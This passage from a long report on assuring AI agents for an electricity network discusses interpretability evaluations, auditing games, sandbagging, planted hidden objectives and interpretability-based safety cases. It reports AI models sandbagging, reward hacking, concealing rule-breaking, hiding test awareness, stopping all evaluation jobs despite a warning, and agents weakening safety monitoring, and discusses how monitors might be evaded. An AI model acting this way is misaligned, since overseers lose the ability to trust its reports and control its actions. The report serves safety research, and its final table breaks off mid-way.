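How much of the evidence still holds after retraining depends on its type. A test record strictly applies only to the old version. A proof also applies only to the old version, but a computer can repeat it, perhaps in minutes for a network as small as those in ACAS Xu. The case for the overhead line's monitor still holds without new work, because it assumed nothing about the agent. A manager who expects frequent updates therefore has a strong reason to rest as much of the safety case as possible on components outside the model.

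Operators that buy a general-purpose model have less control. The developer may replace the model for reasons unrelated to power lines, and the operator may not know what changed. The contract should let the operator keep an approved version until it has tested the next one.

### What carries over to general-purpose agents

The practice of matching rigour to consequence carries over easily. The manager can classify the agent's possible failures before choosing its tier, and require less evidence to rule out a clumsy rerouting than a wrong disconnection. A principle in EASA's 2026 conference paper also fits Tiers 1 and 2 well. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output unchecked, the evidence should match the risk. Under this principle, the agent has to meet a higher standard of evidence if a controller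 approves every plan without reading it.

Run-time assurance also works for other agents that can take only a narrow range of actions. For example, an interlock can check every switching command against a few fixed rules. An agent that writes software or answers emails can take a much wider range of actions, and fixed rules separate harmful sentences from harmless ones much less reliably than they separate 69°C from 67°C.

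Learning assurance is harder to apply to an agent that reads diagrams, fault reports and messages. If a network has five inputs, each divided into ten intervals, its developer has 100,000 combinations to cover with data. The agent has no such list of inputs, and its operator rarely sees the data that trained the model. EASA's 2024 guidance does not yet cover large language models.

The greatest obstacle is that nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose agent. ACAS Xu takes five numbers and chooses among five pieces of advice, and its designers had a table of the right answers to compare it with, but they still wrote a property that turned out to be wrong. The agent has no table of correct plans, and a solver can't check a condition like "keep the customers supplied and treat them fairly".

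An interlock or a proof can rule out actions that the operator has specified, but not harm that nobody thought to list. For example, an interlock could prevent the agent from energising a line where a crew is working, but if the agent can also send messages, it could still tell the crew that a live line is dead. The operator could take away the agent's access to messages, but it can't remove every such channel from an agent whose job is to communicate. For the channels that remain, the operator has to depend on the model's own behaviour, including in situations that nobody has specified or tested.

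## Testing how well a developer understands its model

If nobody can specify or test everything an agent might do, a reviewer can also test how well the developer understands it. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) proposed assessing whether a developer understands what sort of model its training produced and why. The developer of the network operator's agent would have to explain why the model chooses one switching plan over another, and the reviewer would test the explanation.

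### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger argues that a model may be trying to deceive the people testing it. A model with goals of its own could behave well until the testing ends, and so could a model that is only predicting what a deceptive AI would do. To catch either one, testers have to outwit a capable adversary. Hubinger thinks this could be harder than finding a training process that doesn't produce deceptive models. He also worries that if a model counted as safe once it passed behavioural tests, developers would have little reason to do anything more about deception.

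*When can we trust model evaluations?*, a follow-up from July 2023, makes an exception for tests of capability, arguing that behavioural tests are probably good enough to establish what a model can do. If testers train a model directly on a task, the training penalises it whenever it holds back. But training does nothing to stop a model from merely pretending to share its developer's aims, because a model that pretends already gets good marks.

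Hubinger therefore wants to keep behavioural tests and add a test of understanding that gets stricter as the model's measured capability rises. The network operator could apply the same rule to authority by requiring a better explanation of the model for Tier 4 than for Tier 2.

He would let the developer reach its understanding by any method, including interpretability or a good argument from the way the model was trained. The understanding must be good enough to catch dangerous failures, and it must cover the worst case. A test that checks average performance on a narrow set of inputs would have the same weakness as the behavioural tests it is supposed to supplement.

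Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to prove that they understood a model. He wasn't sure anyone had ever understood one well enough. Researchers have since worked on several candidate tests, but a developer could pass each of them without the understanding that matters.

### Causal scrubbing

If an explanation of a model is right, some changes to the model's activations should not affect its performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by making those changes and measuring how much performance drops.

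Take a small network that should raise an alarm if either of two power lines is overloaded. An engineer claims that part A of the network tracks whether line 1 is overloaded, part B does the same for line 2, and part C is irrelevant. The tester runs the network on one set of meter readings but swaps in activations recorded on other sets:

- For part C, any other set of readings will do.
- For part A, the tester picks a random set in which line 1 has the same status, overloaded or not, whatever else differs.
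- For part B, the tester does the same with line 2.

The tester makes all the swaps at once and repeats the process many times. If the engineer is right, the alarm stays as accurate as before. The score is the percentage of the original performance that remains after the swaps.

Redwood Research tested three explanations of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. The most detailed explanation recovered 72 per cent of the model's performance, and the two less detailed ones recovered 84 and 88 per cent. The researchers also tested the standard explanation of how a two-layer language model continues a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. It recovered only 35 per cent, which rose to 86 per cent when they added further paths through which information could flow.

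Vaguer explanations tend to score better because they allow fewer swaps. If an explanation treats every part of the model as relevant, it allows no swaps, so it scores 100 per cent and explains nothing. This is Hubinger's main objection to using causal scrubbing as a safety test. According to a reply to his proposal, Redwood was experimenting with two remedies, which were penalising an explanation for its size and letting an adversary put back parts that had been treated as unimportant. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* also includes a test of whether a circuit, the small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour, contains unnecessary parts.

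*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard: removing the supposedly unimportant parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for the most damaging ones.

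Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two things that always occur together in the data. If every line with a crew on it also has a yellow tag in the network diagram, the explanation "the agent checks for crews" would pass even if the agent only checks for tags. Such an agent would miss a crew if somebody forgot to tag the line.

For large models, the more immediate problem is that honest explanations score badly. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained to be easier to read, and even their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped invent causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability research.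 He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy.

It is also unclear what a score means. One member of the team regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. A manager who hears that an explanation recovers 86 per cent of a model's performance can't tell whether the other 14 per cent includes a rare, dangerous mistake.

### Predicting the model

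Understanding a model should let people predict what it does in untested conditions, so an obvious test is to ask for such predictions. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a demanding version in 2023. A government would supply a few hundred new prompts, and the developer would have to predict the probability of each likely next token without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", the developer might predict a 4 per cent chance of "unlocked" and a 1.5 per cent chance of "achieved". It could use other AI systems only if it could predict them equally well. The developer would pass if its average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, stayed below a fixed limit.

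Turner expected the test to be extremely hard. He thought that passing it would probably take a serious research effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters. But critics soon found ways to cheat. A developer could train its model to give very simple answers unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only during tests. It could also train the model to rely on crude word statistics, which are easy to predict.

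Hubinger has more fundamental objections to prediction tests. Someone who knows a lot about ordinary text could predict much of what a language model writes without knowing anything about how the model works. A developer could also make predictions by training a similar model and watching what it does. And testers can't set up some of the cases that matter most, because a deceptive model might wait for a sign they can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

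Turner first presented his test as sufficient for deploying a powerful model. After an exchange with Hubinger, he agreed that it wasn't and kept it as one test among several. In 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed that pretrained models would turn out to be deceptive. If he is right, Hubinger's main reason for testing understanding disappears. The network operator would still have a reason to test it, because an agent without hidden motives can still make a bad decision in a storm unlike any in its training data.

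A reviewer can deal with part of the problem by adding a comparison group. Say the reviewer invents thirty outages unlike any on record, such as two flooded substations during a heatwave. The developer writes down which switches the agent will operate first and why. A second group, which has the agent's test record but not the developer's explanation, does the same. If both groups predict the agent's actions equally well, the explanation has added nothing. The comparison would show whether the explanation helps predict the agent's actions in unusual outages, but not in cases that nobody can stage.

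### Removing a behaviour by removing data

Hubinger suggested another test in a comment on his own proposal. Testers pick one of the model's behaviours, and the developer has to eliminate it using only the removal of examples from the training data. Adding examples of better behaviour would be easier but would not show that the developer knew where the old behaviour came from.

Suppose the developer thinks the agent learned its upstream-first habit from one utility's records. The developer can test this by removing those records and retraining the model. If the habit disappears and the agent is otherwise unchanged, the developer probably knows why training produced the habit. Few other tests give evidence of whether a developer knows this.

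A developer could still pass by luck or by deleting too much data. Deleting every record that mentions switching would remove the habit along with everything useful, and a second training run might produce a different habit no matter what the developer deleted. The developer should name the data in advance, remove as little as possible, and train a comparison model with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed.

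Cost is the main obstacle, because retraining a frontier model could take most of a developer's budget. Hubinger accepted that the test was too expensive as stated but hoped someone would find a good approximation. A developer could run the test on a smaller model, though that model might have learned the habit from different data.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof turns an explanation of a model into a guarantee about the model's performance. Someone writes a program that uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The explanation is good if the program is short and the minimum is close to the model's actual accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, however it was produced, which is one of the things Hubinger asked for.

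*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried the idea on 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models use a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

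Guaranteeing the model's accuracy without an explanation of how it works requires running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. An explanation lets the program skip most of them.

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation; tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
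| More detail on how the paths work | 2 million | 70.2% |

This method exposes the weakness of the explanation that everything matters. That explanation allows no shortcuts, so proving it takes as long as trying every input. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying every ten-token input would take 10⁵⁰ runs.

The guarantee drops from 99.9 to 70.2 per cent because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The models are 99.9 per cent accurate, but small unexplained errors in different components might add up instead of cancelling out, and the proof can't rule this out. Gross and colleagues consider this the key challenge for the method. The problem would presumably be much worse in a model with a hundred layers.

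Even a short, tight proof may be irrelevant if it guarantees the wrong thing. Gross and colleagues proved average accuracy over all inputs, but an agent that is 99.9 per cent accurate on average could still fail whenever a crew is working on the line. Their method works for any performance measure that someone can specify formally, which again excludes most of what a general-purpose agent does.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how far researchers are from fully understanding even very small networks. The centre judges an explanation by whether it can be used to estimate a network's performance as accurately as running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computing. The largest network the centre thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It would consider matching random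 sampling on a 432-parameter network a major breakthrough. The ACAS Xu networks each have about thirty times as many parameters as that network.

The centre doesn't require the explanation to be understandable to any person, and it could be as large as the network itself. A developer might one day pass such a test with an explanation that only a computer can use. Passing could be very good evidence for safety, but the manager would have to trust the program that checks the explanation.

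### Auditing games

An auditing game can test understanding without a formal definition of it, because the people who hid the fault know what the auditors should find. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to give whatever answers the model believed the automated graders in its training would rate highly, including answers that exploited flaws in the graders. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective looked for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This suggests that access matters a lot, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

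The auditors did worse in the UK AI Security Institute's game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid some of their ability in tests, and three were harmless but had distracting quirks. The auditors first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing the activations. They correctly identified one sandbagger but missed the other and accused all three harmless models.

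The auditors then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, and got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They also warn that one team of auditors and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

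Hubinger objects that auditing games test tools rather than anyone's understanding of a particular model. If a developer's staff win every game, they have shown that they can find the kinds of faults used in the games. The developer still has to use the same tools on the model it wants to release and report what it finds.

### AuditBench

Human auditors are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. The benchmark's 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, planted in one of four ways. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

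The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
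| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many fragments of text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings that the model's answers must start with | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

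The best tools did not use the model's internals. Having a model write the user's messages worked especially well on the one that flattered Anthropic's researchers. That model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with this clue the investigator found the flattery in 29 of 32 attempts across two versions of it. None of the tools that use internals helped find this behaviour.

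Tools that use internals helped on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though several other tools did better. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that use internals made the investigator slightly worse on average.

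The results were poor partly because the investigator used its tools badly, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The "honest" version of a model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so these results are stronger evidence about this combination of investigator and tools than about interpretability itself.

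The benchmark may also be flawed, because some of its models may rarely show their planted behaviour, and an auditor can hardly be blamed for missing it in those models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The paper's method, which retrains a limited set of the model's parameters, then worked on all seven. The choice of control model suggests that the paper used AuditBench's smaller versions, so the benchmark's main results may be less affected.

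### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults in models because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) observes, it is often unknown whether and how a model is naturally misaligned. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. But a manager wants to know about faults that nobody planted, and there is only weak evidence that auditors who find planted faults will also find those.

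Planted faults could be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Developers usually add them at the end, with a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave an obvious mark on the model's activations. A fault that emerged gradually from a large and varied training run might not. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted faults could also be harder to find. The models in their study had been trained directly to sandbag, so they never had to reason about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, unless it also learned to avoid detection.

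*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. The researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that the versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with tools that read activations. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average. The figure was about 11 per cent when the researchers blended the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise.

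They also trained fresh models on the ordinary-looking output of models that already had a quirk. The new models showed the quirk as often as the old ones, but the tool found it only 16 per cent of the time. Most of the best results depended on comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was added. A frontier model often has no such clean version, because nobody knows when in training a fault appeared.

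The models had about a billion parameters and silly quirks, so the exact percentages won't apply to a frontier model. But the results show that a tool's success rate can fall to a quarter when only the training method changes. An auditor who has practised on one kind of planted fault should expect a similar drop on another kind.

More realistic models aren't always harder to audit, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault often damages the rest of the model. One published model organism had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and couldn't give reasons, which made it harder to investigate, independently of any concealment. Among the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, they found that one simple method of reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

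Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, sex and age in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The more medically competent models revealed more about the racial bias, while the models that were better at ordinary conversation revealed less about the bias about sex. No standard adjustment can therefore convert a success rate on planted faults into the rate for natural ones. A developer that relies on an audit should at least report how its auditors did on faults planted in several ways, including the hardest.

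Natural faults also test a developer's understanding once they cause incidents. Hubinger suggested that if AI progresses slowly enough, it might be acceptable to require developers only to explain each failure after it happens. A developer that could explain every past failure exactly would have met a high standard. OpenAI did not meet that standard for the agents that weakened its safety monitoring.

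Explaining failures afterwards is good enough only where people can recover from them, as Hubinger recognised. Requiring such explanations is therefore reasonable for the agent at Tier 3. If the agent reroutes power in a way nobody expected, the manager can return it to Tier 2 until the developer has explained why the agent did so and has used the explanation to predict correctly when it would do so again.

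## Building a safety case from a model's internals

At Tier 4, the manager can't wait for a failure and ask for an explanation, because by then a customer on a home ventilator may have died. The safety case has to argue in advance that the agent will choose its commands well, even in emergencies that nobody can stage. One way to argue this is to look inside the model for signs of dangerous intentions, such as a plan to hide a mistake, and show that there are none. Anthropic published a sketch of such a case in 2024. Its later risk reports on real models use some of the same evidence but rely on it much less.

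### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

For each token that a language model processes, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers record these activations over a large amount of text and train a sparse autoencoder to describe each list as a combination of a few features. If *x* is one such list, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

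It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *c* and *d* to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all the recorded tokens:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and individual features might not represent anything in particular. The directions *d*ᵢ have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

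In 2024, Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. The researchers acknowledged that the set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The label "line under repair" is therefore a hypothesis, and the feature might instead respond to any mention of maintenance.

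The penalty also hides faint signals. Suppose a concept is present in the activations with strength *s*, and one feature represents it without overlapping any other. A feature strength of *f* then costs (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at

*f* = *s* − λ/2

or at zero if *s* is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a concept present at strength 0.15 does not register at all. Some newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features, but a faint concept can still lose its place to stronger ones.

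Researchers can also strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of *d*ᵢ to the activations, or suppress it by subtracting one, which they call steering. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated answers. Steering therefore gives evidence about what a feature causes as well as what it correlates with.

### How a probe differs

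With a probe, the researcher chooses the property first. Engineers at the network operator might record the agent's activations for 1,000 diagrams with a crew on the line and 1,000 without, label each one, and fit

probability of a crew = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training finds the single direction *w* and the offset *b* that best separate the two groups. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every token, but it can detect only a property that somebody thought of and could illustrate with examples. A sparse autoencoder can find features nobody was looking for, though it may have no feature for the property that matters most.

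Researchers can also use probes to look for misconduct. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, rather than by doing the task. Goodfire's probes can detect it while the model is still working.

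The operator could use its crew probe as a cross-check. If the work register shows a crew on a line and the probe indicates that the agent has not represented one, the control system could hold the plan for a controller to review. But the engineers can do this only if they run the model themselves. Customers who use a model through its developer's servers usually can't see its activations, so they depend on what the developer reports.

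### Grosse's sketch

The Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse wrote the 2024 sketch for a hypothetical future model capable of serious sabotage. Two companion sketches were based on AI control and incentives analysis. Grosse stressed that his sketch was not an official plan and that none of the three fully dealt with the risk. The interpretability sketch relies on sparse autoencoders "or similar techniques", according to the online summary *safety cases*. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

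1. The developer has found the features that matter. A feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in a sound model. A feature of medium concern, such as deception, is a problem only in some contexts. To find them, the developer looks at which features become active when it instructs the model to misbehave or disturbs its activations until it does.
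2. The developer monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company. For medium-concern features, it also checks the context. A deception feature is harmless while the agent writes a training quiz about fraud, but not while it tells a crew that a line is dead.
3. The model behaves the same whether or not it takes the situation for a test. Researchers check this by steering the features that represent being tested and looking for changes in behaviour.
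4. The tools work on known faults. The developer checks this with auditing games on model organisms built to evade the tools.
5. If high-concern features are active more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

In the last step, the developer commits in advance to which result would defeat its own safety case. Few of the company policies described earlier do this for a model's own conduct. But the step requires a very low rate of false alarms. If the network operator's agent drafts 20,000 plans a year at 2,000 tokens each, a monitor that checks every token has to check 40 million tokens a year. To keep false alarms below five a year, it must raise one less than once in 8 million tokens. A developer whose model produces billions of tokens a day would need a far lower rate.

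The argument also assumes that the model can't hide from the monitor by controlling its own activations. Grosse expected such hiding to be far beyond the model's abilities as long as nobody trained it against the monitor, though he noted that a real safety case would have to justify this claim. One commenter proposed an easy experiment in which researchers ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then see whether larger models do this better.

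### How to find a feature that almost never fires

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an AI safety researcher, asked how a developer would find the features of high concern. These features must be inactive in nearly all normal use, or the withdrawal rule would remove every model. But an autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training activations.

The training objective makes this hard. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens and lowers the loss by *g* each time, it lowers the average loss by *pg*. A feature for apostrophes in place names, active once in 10,000 tokens, lowers the average 10,000 times as much as a feature with the same *g* that is active once in 100 million. An autoencoder with a limited number of features will mostly represent common concepts, and it has no examples from which to learn a concept that never appears in its training data.

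Goldowsky-Dill listed some ways round this. The developer could extract features from the model as it was before safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write. It could also instruct the model to misbehave, but a well-trained model ought to refuse to do anything catastrophic. With any of these methods, the developer has to hope that the feature would also become active if the model misbehaved unprompted. Goldowsky-Dill thought a developer might gather enough evidence to think this likely, but would find it hard to be highly confident.

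He was more hopeful about features of medium concern, because models show them in harmless settings. A developer could find a deception feature by having the model play a dishonest car salesman, then check whether the same feature is active when a model organism vouches for code that contains a backdoor.

Grosse agreed that finding high-concern features was an open problem and might not be possible. He suggested that a combination of features might work where no single feature did. For example, an alarm could go off when a feature for harmful intent is active and a feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character is not. This would reduce false alarms when people use the model to write fiction, but someone would still have to find the intent feature. Grosse also thought the argument could use circuits instead of features.

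Another commenter identified a stronger assumption, that a model can't commit sabotage unless one of the *known* features is active. If the agent could conceal a switching error using a combination of unlabelled features, the monitor would not raise an alarm. The same commenter estimated that a good enough feature, together with a willingness to shut the model down, would cut the risk from a deployment more than fivefold, but doubted that anyone would find such a feature.

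### The first reports on real models

Anthropic's staff claimed less when they assessed a real model than when they discussed hypothetical ones. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began. They saw a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that it would act on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

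Anthropic called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company had shown the risk to be below a set level, when it was only describing the risk as it saw it. An internal team and METR reviewed the report with access to further evidence, and both agreed with the overall rating but doubted parts of the argument. No decision depended on the report, since Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require a safety case.

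In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a team member recalls that they had already spent more than two years on safety cases, including some for hypothetical future models. Their focus changed "quite dramatically" when they had to establish what interpretability evidence they had or could get soon.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, based on four claims: that experience with earlier models and knowledge of the training gave no strong reason to expect dangerous goals, that an alignment assessment had found none, that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and that it was not very good at hidden reasoning or long tasks. Interpretability was one of seven kinds of support for the third claim, and it took up about a page of the roughly hundred-page report, under the heading "Exploratory interpretability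 investigations".

In Grosse's sketch, evidence from the model's internals had to show that the model was not engaged in sabotage. Here it only had to help show that the model had not fooled its testers, which is a more reasonable use given the state of the tools.

One of those tools describes activations in sentences instead of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the tool in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Because the training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately, whether or not they are true, the researchers checked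 their findings with other methods.

### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's abilities and testing, made more use of internal evidence. Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of their methods. They then estimated which features had contributed to a given action. The usual calculation multiplies a feature's strength by how much a small change in that strength would change the output. This helps to separate features that drive an action from those that are merely active at the time.

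Some of the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features were active while early versions of the model broke rules to finish a task, as the Institute for Security and Technology also notes. In one case, the model was asked to stop one evaluation job on a system and stopped them all, despite an explicit warning to be careful. Another summary of the card, *Section 4a*, adds that researchers regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed neither.

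They also found that the model occasionally worked out internally how a grader would score its answer, and even how to disguise what it had done, without writing any of this down. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite, the model considered that it might be in a test without saying so, according to the wiki page *claude mythos preview*.

An agent's written reasoning may leave out the consideration that decided its plan, so a controller who approves switching plans by reading the agent's explanations may not see it. Evidence from the model's internals is weaker on motives. A feature for avoiding suspicion might be active because the model is trying to do so, or because the situation resembles stories in which people avoid suspicion.

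Grosse's withdrawal rule might not have stopped Mythos Preview. A feature such as "strategic manipulation" is also likely to be active when a model summarizes a spy novel, so a developer would probably class it as medium concern and check the context. The context was bad in these cases, but the sketch's automatic rule covers only high-concern features. A developer that wants to keep its model in use therefore has an incentive to class features that could trigger withdrawal as medium concern. An outside reviewer should see the classification before monitoring starts.

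Anthropic also used features to monitor training. An automated pipeline sampled transcripts and looked for activity in features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, according to the summary *Section 4b*. UK AISI's work on safety cases distinguishes using interpretability to detect misalignment from using it to remove misalignment. The two uses can conflict. If a developer trains a model until its deception feature stops activating, the model may have stopped deceiving people or may represent deception in some other way, and the developer can no longer use the feature to tell which.

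### How much weight the findings carried

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the card, rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. It based the rating on estimates of how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security.

Anthropic considered the possibility that a model might behave well for many months after release because it had decided it could not risk getting caught. Good behaviour would not be enough to show that such a model was safe. Anthropic thought this strategy very unlikely in models up to Opus 4.6, mainly because they were not good enough at hiding things. It was "further reassured" by internal evidence from a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models.

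Anthropic rightly used evidence from the model's internals where behavioural evidence was insufficient, but only to supplement an argument that the model's abilities were limited. That argument gets weaker as models improve. The company also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models this time, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous releases. Unless evidence from internals improves at least as fast as the models do, the whole safety case gets weaker with each new model.

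Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no dangerous coherent goals and that it misbehaved to complete difficult tasks. This fits what was known about the incidents. But one would also expect a model with worse motives to show signs of representing its actions as rule-breaking, so the conclusion had to rest mainly on other evidence.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

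The replay of the July hacking incident later showed the same weakness, with the model recognising that an action was forbidden and taking it anyway. An operator could not have predicted from the June finding where or how often this would happen, but could still have concluded that the model's ability to recognise a forbidden action was no reason to expect restraint.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, none of them specifically about internals. One is that the model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the model's actual training and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat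 unlikely".

Four moderate arguments add up to a strong one only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each reduces the odds of misalignment by a factor of five. If they are fully independent, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 5⁴, or 625. If all four depend on the model not having recognised its tests, and it did recognise them, together they could leave the odds almost unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Internal evidence could help most here, because researchers can look for awareness that the model never puts into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique for this, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to express even if it doesn't.

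By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The signs of concealment in April and of knowing transgression in June had not led it to raise the rating to "low".

The latest system card, from November 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. It includes a more specific measure of test awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do.

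| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
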